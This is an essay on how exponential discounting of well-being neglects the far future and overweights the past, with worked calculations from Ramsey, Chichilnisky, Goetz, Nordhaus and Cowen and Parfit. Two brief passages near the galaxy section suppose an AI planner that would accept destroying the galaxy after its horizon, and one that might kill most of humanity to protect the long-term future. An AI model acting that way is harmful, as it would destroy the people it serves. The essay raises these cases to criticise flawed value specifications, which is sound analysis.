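# How exponential discounting misstates human values: the neglected far future and the overweighted past

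## What a discounted sum is

Exponential discounting is a way of adding up good and bad things that happen at different times. Each further year of delay reduces an event's weight by the same percentage, and the reductions compound like interest. Businesses and governments routinely discount money this way. Some economists also discount well-being, meaning how well a life goes for whoever lives it, with results that are much harder to accept.

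Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, worked out two examples in a 2008 blog post, using a discount rate of 5% a year. At that rate, saving one person from torture today would justify the torture of 168 people a century later. The second example applies the rate to the past. The authorities in Rome burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake in 1600, 408 years before Yudkowsky wrote. Saving Bruno would justify burning 1,226,786,652 people alive in 2008. The same rate therefore gives people in the future far too little weight and Bruno far too much.

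Yudkowsky accepted the ordinary reasons for wanting things sooner, such as inflation, the return on other investments, or the chance that a disaster will intervene. He objected to the idea that clean water for a poor family is literally 5% more important in 2008 than clean water for a similar family in 2009. He considered this discrimination by date of birth or date of need, no better than discrimination by race.

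### Weights, factors and rates

A discounted sum is the total of well-being over all times, with each time's amount first multiplied by its weight. Write w₀ for the well-being in the year that gets full weight, w₁ for the well-being one year later, and so on. The sum is

V = w₀ + d·w₁ + d²·w₂ + d³·w₃ + …

The number d is the discount factor, by which the weight is multiplied for each further year. The discount rate is the percentage by which the weight falls each year, so a factor of 0.95 is a rate of 5%. The amounts can belong to one person or to everybody alive that year. If d is 1, every year has the same weight and V is a plain total, so someone who rejects discounting can still use the formula.

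Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments, and we can put numbers on how well the next three years will go. The first treatment gives 120 units of well-being this year, 100 next year and 80 the year after. The second gives 80, then 100, then 122. The second has the higher undiscounted total, 302 to 300. A discount factor of 0.95 gives the three years weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.9025. The totals become 287.2 for the first treatment and 285.1 for the second, so the first now ranks higher even though the well-being in each year is the same.

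A sum of this kind omits some things people might care about. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that it cannot reflect a preference for a steady life over one with large ups and downs and the same discounted total. When the sum covers many people, a unit also counts the same whether it goes to someone well off or someone badly off, which many philosophers reject. In her survey *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves sets this second dispute aside as largely separate from the question of time, which seems right for most purposes. One can argue about whether a death in 2126 matters as much as a death today without first deciding how to distribute things among people within a year.

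There is a nuisance about the numbers. Yudkowsky took 5% off each year, so he multiplied by 0.95. Economists often divide instead: in the version that Frederick and colleagues set out, the weight on well-being k years away is (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ, where ρ is the rate, and a rate of 5% means dividing by 1.05 each year. Others treat time as continuous, as Greaves does, and the weight at a constant rate r is then e⁻ʳᵗ. All of them call it 5%. Here is how many people at the later date would balance one person at the earlier date:

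| What "5% a year" means | 100 years apart | 408 years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.95 | 169 | 1.23 billion |
| Continuous, e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ᵗ | 148 | 724 million |
| Divide by 1.05 | 131 | 442 million |

(The exact figure in the first cell is 168.9, which Yudkowsky rounded down.) Dividing by 1.05 removes only about 4.76% of the weight each year, so the rate is slightly lower than 5% by the definition above, even though it has the same name. The gap is modest over a century but grows to nearly a factor of three over four centuries, so two authors who seem to disagree may only be using different conventions.

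### Money and well-being

Most discount rates in public documents apply to money or goods, and these can differ from a discount rate on well-being, which economists in this setting call utility. Frank Ramsey explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). A person who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r has to be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1+r) in a year, because either can be swapped for the other. The person's discount rate for money is therefore r, but their discount rate for utility may be different. If they will be richer next year, an extra pound will do less good then, and this alone could be why they want the pound now.

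"Caring less about the future" can mean two different things. Frederick and colleagues use *time discounting* to cover any reason for caring less about a later consequence, and *time preference* only for preferring to have the utility itself sooner. Pure time preference is the strictest form of time preference. It means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later, not because of risk, wealth or lost opportunities.

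Economists connect the two rates with what they call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the rate for discounting goods, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. The Greek letter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a 1% rise in consumption makes a further pound about 1% less useful; if η is 2, about 2% less. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the rate for discounting well-being itself. The rate on goods is therefore δ plus an allowance for the fact that later people will probably be richer. Some papers, including Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, write ρ instead of δ; Millner calls it the pure rate of social time preference.

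Ramsey never printed this rule, as Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, but he came within one step of it. He showed that, on the best path of saving, the usefulness of an extra pound falls each year at the interest rate minus the discount rate on utility, r − δ. If consumption grows at rate g, the definition of η implies that this usefulness falls at rate ηg. Setting the two rates equal gives the rule.

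The published figures that Greaves collects illustrate the difference. A French government report of 2005 put growth at 2%, η at 2 and δ at zero for periods under thirty years, giving a rate of 4%. A French official using these figures would discount a euro twenty years away quite heavily but give the well-being of people twenty years away its full weight. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1% for δ, 2% for growth and 2 for η, which makes 5%. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for the British government used 0.1%, 1.3% and 1, which makes 1.4%. A pound's worth of consumption a century from now is worth about 25 pence today at Stern's rate and less than one penny at Nordhaus's. Greaves traces their disagreement about how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to the gap between their rates. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points in that gap comes from δ. According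 to Beard and Kaczmarek, even Stern's 0.1% is an allowance for the chance of human extinction, so his pure time preference in the strict sense is zero.

Yudkowsky's 5% is an ordinary discount rate for goods but a high one for well-being, since the highest δ among the five publications in Greaves's list is 2%. At 1%, with a factor of 0.99, one person tortured today counts as much as about 2.7 people tortured in a century, and saving Bruno would justify burning about 60 people in 2008. I doubt that many people who recoil at a billion would be comfortable with 60, and any rate above zero still gives the earlier person more weight.

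### Dates and delays

There are two ways to choose where a list of weights starts. Date-based weights are fixed to calendar dates, so they don't depend on who is judging or when. For example, the year 2000 might get a weight of 1, 2001 a weight of 0.95, 2002 a weight of 0.9025 and so on, and judges in 1950 and 2050 would both have to use that list. Delay-based weights depend on how far a year is from the moment of judging. The current year always gets a weight of 1, and the next year always gets 0.95.

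This makes no practical difference to choices about the future as long as the rate is constant. Suppose that in 2026 a hospital can fund only one of two programmes. One will produce 100 units of well-being in 2030, and the other will produce 115 units in 2033.

- With date-based weights counted from 2000, the weights for the two years are 0.2146 and 0.1840. The programmes score 21.5 and 21.2.
- With delay-based weights counted from 2026, the weights are 0.8145 and 0.6983. The programmes score 81.5 and 80.3.

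The scores are on different scales, but the first programme scores higher both times, by the same proportion. Only the three-year gap matters to the comparison. Multiplying 115 by 0.95 three times gives 98.6, which is less than 100. The hospital would get the same answer if it repeated the comparison in 2029 or counted its dates from 1066.

The American economist Paul Samuelson had already seen this in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, quotes his remark that a person's spending plan comes out the same whether the person discounts from the start of the period or always from the present moment. (With a rate that varies by delay the agreement can fail, and a plan that was best when made may stop being best later.)

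The two kinds of weight treat the past differently. If a date-based weight falls by 5% with every later date, it rises with every earlier one, so a list with a constant rate gives 1600 vastly more weight than 2008. With delay-based weights, one has to choose how to treat the past. The formula in Frederick and colleagues starts at the present and runs only forwards, so it doesn't specify a weight for last year. One could extend it backwards unchanged, which gives Yudkowsky's billion. One could also give everything in the past full weight, or let the weight shrink with distance in both directions, in which case Bruno's death would count for less than a death in 2008.

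Yudkowsky's figure about torture in a century follows from a 5% discount rate on future well-being, whichever kind of weight one has in mind. His figure about Bruno also requires assuming that the same rule applies to past events. A defender of discounting can reject that assumption, and much of the argument about the past is over whether rejecting it is justified.

### Where the form came from

Neither of the two men credited with this model recommended it as a guide to what is good. In 1928 Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and in the main part of his paper he gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination." He introduced a constant discount rate only in a later section, to see how it would change his results. In his example, enjoyment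 now is twice as desirable as the same enjoyment in a hundred years and four times as desirable as in two hundred, a mild rate of roughly 0.7% a year.

Samuelson wanted to measure utility, and on Fievet's reading the theory of choice over time was a by-product. He considered a person who has a sum of money to spend over a fixed period and earns interest on whatever is left unspent. If you know how the person discounts later satisfaction, you can work back from their pattern of spending to how much each extra pound is worth to them. Samuelson therefore had to assume some form of discounting, and he assumed a constant rate, "for simplicity" and "in the first instance". Fievet notes that he did not go on to consider another form.

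Samuelson wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum. On ethics, Frederick and colleagues quote his statement that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed."

Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest, according to Frederick and colleagues. They say it quickly became both a standard for public policy and a description of how people behave. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the model's standing as a norm of rationality owes most to a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz, who linked a constant discount rate to sticking with one's plans.

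Ramsey's own view is a little less certain. Some time before the 1928 paper, he gave an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private discussion society at Cambridge, and said that he saw time in perspective, as one sees space, with near things large. He said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that this was a long way off and its present value after discounting was "almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* leave open whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was only presenting a more respectable view for a journal.

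## How the far future drops out of the sum

Ramsey told the Apostles that the end of the world has a present value of almost nothing. The formula for the discounted sum lets us calculate how close to nothing it is, using only the discount factor, a date, and a limit on how good any one year can get.

### A ceiling on later history

Suppose that the well-being of everyone alive in a year, added together, always lies between 0 and some maximum M. The years from T onwards contribute most if every one of them reaches the maximum. In that case they add

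M·dᵀ + M·dᵀ⁺¹ + M·dᵀ⁺² + … = M·dᵀ/(1 − d)

If S is the left-hand side, multiplying S by d gives the same series without its first term. So S − dS = M·dᵀ, and dividing by 1 − d gives the result.

Setting T to 0 gives the value of an endless history in which every year is as good as possible, M/(1 − d). At 5% a year that is 20M, so the whole of this history is worth only as much as twenty of its years without discounting. Because dᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows, from some year on, all of later history together is worth less than one best possible year now.

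| Discount rate | Endless best history, in best years now | Later history is worth less than one best year now from year | Less than one best day now from year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 459 | 1,046 |
| 3% | 33 | 116 | 309 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 174 |

Counting from 2026, a 5% rate makes everything from the year 2200 onwards worth less than one day.

Raising M to allow for a future far larger than the present makes surprisingly little difference. If the best future year holds a thousand times as much well-being as the best year we could have now, the year in the third column moves from 59 to 194 at 5%, and from 459 to 1,146 at 1%. Allowing for misery changes even less. If a year can be as bad as −M, the best and worst futures differ by twice the ceiling, which moves the year to 72 at 5% and 528 at 1%.

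The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in 1983, writing that a 5% rate gives a benefit or harm one year away over a thousand times the weight of an equal one two centuries away. The ratio is more than 16,000 on any of the usual conventions for "5%". Parfit thought such a rate indefensible because, in his view, timing has no moral importance in itself.

### Dictatorship of the present

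In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky (1996) considers an endless sequence of generations whose well-being lies between fixed limits. She proves that every discounted sum of their well-being is what she calls a dictatorship of the present. This means that whenever the sum ranks one possible history strictly above another, there is some date after which no change to either history can reverse the ranking.

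The proof relies only on the ceiling M on each year's well-being. Suppose history A has a higher total than history B, and call the gap G. Because dᵀ goes to zero as T grows, there is a year T late enough that M·dᵀ/(1 − d) is less than G/2. The worst change for A from year T onwards is that A loses all its well-being and B rises to the maximum in every year. Each of these changes that history's total by less than G/2, so the gap closes by less than G and A still ranks higher.

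For example, let M be 100 and the rate 5%, and suppose A's total is 5 units higher than B's. From year 131 onwards the ceiling is about 2.4. A's advantage, equal to a twentieth of one good year, would therefore keep it ahead even if everyone after that date had a life with nothing good in it under A and the best possible life under B.

The word "dictatorship" may suggest more than this. The date depends on which two histories we are comparing, and a smaller gap means a later date. No year has a weight of exactly zero, so if two histories match until the year 10,000, whatever happens afterwards decides between them. The theorem also isn't specific to exponential discounting. Chichilnisky's proof covers any list of weights with a finite total, so even a rate of a millionth of a percent gives a dictatorship of the present. At 0.1%, the rate in Stern's review, all later history combined isn't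 worth less than one best year now until year 6,905. Someone could accept the theorem and be content with that, but a defender of 3% or 5% should worry about how early the dates in the table are.

Chichilnisky's example is an economy that depends on trees. Unless people limit their felling during an initial period, the species later dies out and well-being falls to zero permanently. She shows that for any discount factor, there is some timetable on which felling the forest gives the higher discounted sum. Suppose well-being is 100 units a year, and saving the forest lowers it by 1 unit a year for ten years. Discounted at 5% a year, that reduction totals about 8.0 units. If the collapse would come in year 108, the loss of all well-being from then on totals about 7.9. Felling the forest therefore gives the higher sum, even though it leads to permanent ruin and saving the forest would lower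 well-being by only 1% for ten years.

(Chichilnisky also says that, at 5%, preventing the destruction of the earth in 200 years would be worth about as much as an apartment. This is too low. A year of world output was worth about $30 trillion when she wrote, and discounting it over 200 years at 5% leaves about $1.7 billion. Her comparison works at around 10%.)

Chichilnisky also rejects ranking outcomes by their long-run average, because that would ignore any finite number of generations, including everyone now alive. She proposes a mixture of her own instead. Her practical complaint is that the costs fall today, while the benefits may be fifty or a hundred years away. *Sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 2010) illustrates this with the disposal of nuclear waste.

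### A race across the galaxy

In the blog post *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, Phil Goetz tested whether the future could grow fast enough to make up for its shrinking weight. His assumptions were very generous. Settlers leave the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and put each star to full use the moment they reach it. Goetz treats the galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, densest in the middle. After t years the settlers hold about 120t² stars, with a correction that stays tiny for the first few centuries. The value produced in a year is proportional to the number of stars they hold.

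He set the discount rate equal to the return on investments, which roughly doubles an investor's money every ten years. A benefit's weight therefore halves with every ten years of delay, falling about 6.7% a year, and year t contributes in proportion to t² × 2^(−t/10).

Goetz put the total over all time at 6,006 units and assigned 5,805 of them to the first ten years, which would leave 3.3% for everything later. He had these the wrong way round. The 5,805 units come after year ten, and it is the first ten years that hold 3.3%. The correct shares are:

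| Period | Share of all value, for all time |
|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.3% |
| First 50 years | 67.3% |
| First 100 years | 96.9% |
| First 200 years | 99.99% |

Goetz's conclusion still holds after the correction. After 200 years the settlers hold about 5 million stars. Everything after that, including the settlement of the remaining 99.995% of the galaxy, adds one part in ten thousand to the total value. Between year 200 and year 400 the number of stars grows fourfold, but the weight halves twenty times. In a space with more dimensions, the number of stars would grow as a higher power of t than t², but the repeated halving would still eventually outweigh the growth. Goetz also tried a version in which people live a hundred times faster, so that the weight halves about every five weeks. He correctly calculated that everything after the first ten years then holds about two parts in 10²⁷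 of the value.

A return on investment is a rate for discounting money, so it may be much too high for discounting well-being. But a lower rate only delays the point at which future value becomes negligible. At 1% a year, 99.99% of the discounted value falls in about the first 1,400 years, when the settlers have spread only 1,400 light-years through a disc with a radius of 50,000 light-years.

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Yudkowsky asked how much weight a 5% annual discount rate would give a civilisation spanning the galaxy 100,000 years from now, and the answer is about 10⁻²²²⁷. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom were worth as much as all of present-day Earth, their total discounted value would be about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷ Earths.

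Yudkowsky also criticized would-be builders of artificial general intelligence who could not make their mathematics work for an infinite future and so proposed a planner that ignores everything after 1,000 years. He pointed out that such a planner would have no objection to a plan that blew up the galaxy in year 1,001. The explosion would count against the plan only through the dread of people who learned of it before the cut-off. A smooth discount rate is hardly better. At 5%, the whole of history from year 1,000 onward is worth less than a trillionth of a second of the best possible well-being now, and at 1% it is worth less than two days.

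### When growth wins

Only exponential growth can keep up with exponential discounting. Goetz credits the researcher Carl Shulman with this exception, which would require a loophole in physics that let settlement expand exponentially forever. Goetz adds that new knowledge might also keep raising the value of each star exponentially.

If well-being grows by a proportion g each year, year t contributes w₀ × (d(1 + g))ᵗ to the sum. What matters is whether d(1 + g) is below 1. Here are the results at a discount rate of 5%, with this year's contribution as the unit:

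| Growth of well-being per year | Contribution of year 1,000 | Contribution of year 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 20 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 400 |
| 5.26% (break-even) | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 6% | 1,070 | 2 × 10³⁰ | infinite |

Break-even is slightly above 5% because it takes a rise of 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.26%, to offset a 5% discount. Below that growth rate, the far future still adds almost nothing to the total. If growth stays above it, each later year counts for more than the one before, and the total is infinite. Every policy that sustains such growth has an infinite total, so we can't use the totals to decide which policy is better.

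So exponential discounting cannot reliably give the far future a moderate weight. For year 10,000 to count for between half and twice as much as this year, average growth over ten thousand years would have to stay within a hundredth of a percentage point of break-even. Anyone choosing a discount rate in 2026 could achieve this only by luck.

Goetz thinks that growth of this kind must end, because nothing travels faster than light and a given region of space can hold only so much of value. Chichilnisky also assumes an upper limit on well-being, because without one some histories could have arbitrarily large value, which leads to paradoxes. If there is such a limit, the ceiling applies again once growth stops, and the far future drops out of the sum.

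### Nordhaus's wrinkle

Some economists reply that we need to neglect the far future to some extent, because otherwise it would take everything we have. Nordhaus made this point against Stern's review with an example that Rendall (2019) discusses in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*. In his example, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will slightly reduce consumption for ever, starting in 2200, unless people pay now to prevent it. According to Nordhaus, Stern's assumptions would justify cutting consumption per head from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to stop it falling from $130,000 to $129,870 two centuries later.

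The ceiling formula reproduces his figures. In Stern's review η is 1, so losing 0.1% of one's consumption does the same harm to a rich person as to a poor one, and we can measure well-being by the natural logarithm of consumption. The wrinkle costs each future person about 0.001 units a year. With a discount factor of 0.999, a loss of 0.001 a year from year 200 onwards comes to

0.001 × 0.999²⁰⁰/0.001 ≈ 0.82

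The one-year cut from $10,000 to $4,400 lowers well-being by ln(10,000/4,400), which is also about 0.82. More than half of the loss that Nordhaus asks us to weigh against the cut falls after 2890. If we change only the discount rate on well-being, the largest sacrifice worth making drops to about $133 at 1% and less than a cent at 5%.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a more general version, which Rendall quotes. With no time preference and no end to history, the first generation's sacrifice is finite, but infinitely many later generations each gain something, however small. Whatever share of its income the first generation invests, short of all of it, investing more would be better. A group of Stern's critics asked whether people in the early days of industrialisation ought to have made sacrifices for us, who are richer than they could have imagined. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility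 Discounting Under Risk*, thinks that an undiscounted future would leave everyone now alive with no permissible aim except improving humanity's chances of survival. But he also thinks that a high rate makes long-term benefits count for absurdly little, so he looks for a low positive rate.

Goetz shares this serious worry, even though he finds the effects of discounting alarming. He remarks that an artificial intelligence that discounted heavily might never go into space, but at least it would not kill 90% of the people on Earth for endangering the long-term future.

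A discount rate is an odd way to avoid requiring large sacrifices for small gains to many future people, and Rendall shows that it doesn't even work. Suppose we discount at 4%, the rate he attributes to Nordhaus, and technology shrinks people to five inches tall, as in the film *Downsizing*, so that the planet can hold far more of them. Once there are rather more than 100,000 times as many people as today, maximizing the sum again requires us to give up over half of a year's income, even if each future person gains $130 only once. Giving more weight to the worse off, as the economist Partha Dasgupta suggests, has the same weakness as long as the extra weight is finite.

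The problem in these cases comes from adding up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people, and it can arise even when the benefits are immediate. Rendall gives the example of letting one person starve to give a great many well-off people one chocolate each. Most of us would refuse, however many chocolates we could give, and we wouldn't need a discount rate to explain why.

Tyler Cowen and Parfit had given a similar answer in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that if we believe morality can't require more than a certain sacrifice from any generation, we should say so and act on it. A discount rate instead assumes that benefits become steadily less important the later they come. Suppose that, with the same sacrifice today, we could prevent either a minor catastrophe in the nearer future or a major one further off. Worry about excessive sacrifice gives us no reason to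 prefer preventing the minor one, but a discount rate can. At 5% a year, a disaster that kills 1,000 people in 50 years outweighs one that kills a million people in 200 years.

Their answer leaves open the hard question of how large a sacrifice morality can require. Rendall thinks we may refuse to sacrifice ourselves for people who will be much better off than we are anyway, however many of them there are. He does not extend this to futures in which later people are poorer than we are. Even a 1% chance that climate change impoverishes our descendants means a very large expected number of poorer people, and he sees no excuse for ignoring them.

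### Comparisons that survive any rate

Some comparisons come out the same at every rate. If one policy gives at least as much well-being as another in every year, and more in some year, it has the higher discounted sum whatever the rate. A policy can also fall behind in some years and still win at every rate. Let xₜ be the first policy's lead over the second in year t, and let Xₜ be its running lead, the total of all the yearly leads up to and including that year. If the running lead stays within some limit, then for any d below 1

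x₀ + d·x₁ + d²·x₂ + … = (1 − d) × (X₀ + d·X₁ + d²·X₂ + …)

If the running lead never drops below zero and is positive at some point, the right-hand side is positive. The first policy then wins at any positive discount rate, including 0.1% and 5%.

Two designs for a nuclear waste store cost the same. The first will leak from year 300 to year 399 and the second from year 350 to year 449, and each does the same harm in every year that it leaks. The second design's running total of harm is never higher than the first's, so it is better at every positive discount rate, and the two tie at zero. The discounted sum can therefore rank the designs even at 5%, although both leaks begin more than a century after the point at which all later history is worth less than a day. If the second design cost even slightly more, the choice would again depend on the rate.

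## How a small gain now can outweigh great suffering later

When we pay extra for a safer waste store, we give something up now to spare later people harm. To judge the price with a discounted sum, we need to know how many later harms balance one harm today. The table here follows one in Cowen and Parfit's 1992 paper. It shows how many deaths at a later date count for as much as one death now if we divide a death's weight by one plus the discount rate for each year of delay.

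| Delay | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 50 years | 1.6 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 117 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 19 | 132 | 13,781 |
| 200 years | 7.3 | 369 | 17,293 | 190 million |
| 500 years | 145 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |

At a constant discount rate, doubling the delay squares the number of future deaths that balance one death today. A rate of 5% a year therefore looks tolerable over thirty years, when that number is about four, but monstrous over five hundred, when it is about 39 billion.

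### Radiation and dessert

Cowen and Parfit's main example is radiation escaping from nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for thousands of years. They claimed that, at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. A billion is too high, because the two dates are 399 years apart and one death next year therefore counts for about 285 million later deaths (1.05³⁹⁹). Multiplying by 0.95 each year, instead of dividing by 1.05, gives about 773 million. The ratio reaches a billion after about 404 years with this method and 425 years with the first.

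The mistake is older than their paper. Parfit used the same figures in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) and repeated them in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The main text of the 1984 book uses 500 years instead of 400, which makes the claim true, since one death next year outweighs about 37 billion deaths in 500 years, several times the number of people now alive. (The 1983 chapter also says that, at 10%, effects next year count for more than ten times as much as effects in twenty years. The true ratio is between six and seven and a half, depending on the convention.) The discount rate is still objectionable when the 400-year figure is corrected to 285 million deaths, because anyone appalled at ignoring a billion deaths would hardly accept ignoring that many.

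Parfit says he did not invent the example, because people had seriously proposed discounting future deaths when assessing the risks of nuclear waste. He also considers a legitimate reason to worry less about the later deaths, which is that somebody may invent a cure for radiation sickness over four centuries, so a radiation leak then might kill far fewer people. If we thought the later deaths a billion times less likely, we would be right to worry very little about them. But that belief is about how many people will die, whereas a discount rate on well-being gives less importance even to the deaths that do happen.

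Cowen and Parfit's other example is told from the victim's point of view. You have just turned twenty-one, and you learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert one evening. She died in 30 BC, about 2,055 years before 2026. Over that time, discounting at only 1% a year shrinks a loss by a factor of about 760 million. If the cancer costs you sixty good years, and the whole loss is treated as falling in 2026, advisers at Cleopatra's court who discounted at 1% would have given it the same weight as the loss of two and a half seconds of good life in their own day, and a second helping of dessert could easily be worth more than that.

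### One headache and sixty thousand lifetimes

We can compare deaths with deaths without deciding how bad a death is, but comparing a trivial harm with a terrible one requires a common scale. To tell whether a benefit is greater than a burden, Parfit suggests asking people whether they would go through the burden to get the benefit. He would have the burden come first, because most people care less about what happens to them later and would underestimate a delayed burden.

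Suppose we concluded from questions of this sort that a lifetime of agony is as bad as a million headaches. If a headache lasts a day and the lifetime is eighty years, each day of agony is about 34 times as bad as a day with a headache. That figure is surely too low, but the example doesn't depend on its accuracy.

Suppose we discount at 1% a year and can either spare one person a headache today or spare 60,000 people a lifetime of agony 2,500 years from now.

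1. The factor is 1.01²⁵⁰⁰, or about 64 billion, so a unit of suffering in 4526 has one 64-billionth of the weight of a unit today.
2. A lifetime of agony in 4526 is a million units. Dividing by 64 billion leaves about 0.0000157, or roughly one 64,000th of a headache today.
3. Sixty thousand such lifetimes add up to about 0.94 of a headache.

The discounted sum therefore favours sparing the one headache.

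In general, if one lifetime of agony is as bad as K headaches and N people would suffer it, one headache now outweighs all of their suffering once the delay t is long enough that

(1 + ρ)ᵗ > N × K, or equivalently t > ln(N × K)/ln(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the discount rate. Because of the logarithm, making the suffering worse or more widespread only postpones the result. If a lifetime of agony were as bad as a billion headaches instead of a million, the 1% example would need another 694 years. Lowering the rate also only postpones it. With K at a million, these are the delays after which one headache now outweighs the suffering in each column:

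| Discount rate | One lifetime of agony | 60,000 lifetimes | 8 billion lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 years | 24,800 years | 36,600 years |
| 1% | 1,390 years | 2,490 years | 3,680 years |
| 5% | 283 years | 509 years | 751 years |

At a 5% annual discount rate, one headache today outweighs a lifetime of agony for as many people as now live on Earth, if the agony happens about 750 years from now.

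### What the trade depends on

Someone who rejects this conclusion has to give up something that led to it. Besides a positive rate, the calculation assumes that:

- harms and benefits to different people add up;
- enough small harms or benefits can outweigh any great harm;
- the rate shrinks harms in the same way as benefits;
- the weight keeps shrinking for ever, with no floor.

Refusing to add up suffering across people makes the problem worse, even though such addition causes trouble elsewhere in ethics. Suppose we compare people one at a time and help whoever has the most at stake. After discounting, each person in 4526 has one 64,000th of a headache at stake, so the person with a headache today comes first no matter how many people suffer in 4526. If we added up their suffering, about 64,000 of them would be enough to outweigh today's headache.

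John Rawls held a stricter view, which Parfit calls the Objection to Balancing, that mere benefits to one person can never outweigh a burden on another. We can't use the unqualified view to decide the headache case, because someone bears a burden whichever option we choose. Parfit notes that people often restrict the objection to great burdens. That version could protect the people in 4526, but only if we measure their burden before discounting it, because discounting makes it much smaller than a headache.

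We might instead deny that any number of headaches could be as bad as a lifetime of agony, for example by giving agony strict priority, so that the smallest amount of it outranks any number of headaches. The agony in 4526 would then come first, even with a weight of only one 64-billionth. But strict priority doesn't help when we compare agony with agony, since one lifetime of it today still outweighs 60 billion lifetimes of it in 4526. The same problem arises in the radiation example, which compares deaths with deaths.

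A milder way is to cap the total badness of headaches, say at half the badness of one lifetime of agony. Then no number of headaches today could match a lifetime of agony today. But the cap does not block our trade, because the trade involves only one headache, which is far below the cap, and the discount rate has already reduced the agony of all 60,000 people to slightly less than one headache.

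We can block the trade by discounting only benefits and giving all harms full weight whenever they happen. A lifetime of agony is then again as bad as a million headaches, however late it comes. But this has a strange consequence for happy lives. Suppose someone in 4526 will enjoy a million units of happiness and have one headache. After discounting, the happiness counts for one 64,000th of a unit, while the headache counts for a whole unit, so we ought to take away all the happiness if this would prevent the headache. Nobody would want this done on their behalf. To avoid this, a defender of discounting would have to exempt only the worst harms.

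Setting a minimum weight for future suffering also blocks the trade. Suppose that we discount at 1% a year until the weight reaches one hundredth, after about 463 years, and then hold it there. A lifetime of agony, however distant, would always count for at least 10,000 headaches today. Any minimum above one in a million would stop a single headache today from outweighing even one such lifetime. Parfit thought that a discount rate expressing partiality towards nearer generations should level off like this. He could see why we might care more about our children than our grandchildren, but not why we should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth.

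A floor on the discount weight limits the exchange rate between present and future deaths but doesn't make it fair. With a floor of one hundredth, one death now still outweighs 99 deaths at any date more than 463 years away. Accepting a floor also means giving up exponential discounting, under which the weight never stops falling.

If we set the discount rate to zero and keep addition and comparability, one headache can never outweigh a lifetime of agony; that takes more than a million people with headaches. Many of us would object to that trade too, but this is the same problem as Rendall's chocolates. Discounting lets a single headache now count as much as billions of headaches in the far future.

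### Exempting grave harms

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), Parfit proposed an exception to partiality for severe harms. He wrote that our special relations to some people make no moral difference when our acts may inflict such harms on others. Later versions add an example. Perhaps the American government may generally put the welfare of its own citizens first. But suppose it decides to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and predicts that the fallout will kill several people. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether the tests kill Americans or are moved to the Indian Ocean and kill foreigners instead. He thinks we should take the same view of harms we impose on people in the remote future.

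A believer in pure time preference could object that the example does not apply because it is about nationality. But it seems very hard to explain why being born later weakens someone's claim not to be killed when being foreign does not.

Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, treats Parfit's point as an objection to basing a discount rate on partiality. He suggests that the limits on such a rate may not apply when a decision concerns all living people, as with climate change, because everyone now alive may share reasons to favour one another. The nuclear tests are a difficult case for this suggestion, because if it is wrong for one country to shift its fallout onto another, it isn't clear why it would be acceptable for all living people together to shift theirs onto people not yet born.

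Simon Caney (2008), a political philosopher, argues for a similar protection based on human rights. He opposes the usual practice of judging climate change by adding up costs and benefits, and instead treats it as a threat to human rights. He rejects five arguments for discounting the rights it endangers and concludes that these rights do not become less important over time. If he is right, a person's right not to be killed is as strong in 4526 as it is now.

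These proposals would rule out the radiation trade and the headache trade, at least when our own acts cause the later suffering. Their implications are less clear when we merely fail to prevent it. Suppose that a natural disease will cause the agony in 4526, and that we could prevent it today for the price of a packet of painkillers. Buying the painkillers for ourselves instead would not inflict anything on anyone, so a ban on inflicting grave harms would allow it. If we otherwise keep the 1% rate, relieving the headache again outweighs preventing the agony. To avoid this, the exemption has to cover grave harms that we could prevent as well as those we cause.

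Risk is a further difficulty, because almost everything we do has some small chance of killing somebody later. If future people's rights forbid every such act, they forbid building roads and even the safer waste store. We could multiply each harm by its probability, but then small gains can outweigh grave harms again. If a lifetime of agony is as bad as a million headaches, then even without discounting, a one-in-two-million chance of it counts for only half a headache, so a certain headache outweighs it. People accept trades like this whenever they drive to a shop for painkillers. A defender of rights needs to say how large a risk we may impose, which doesn't follow from the claim that rights keep their importance over time.

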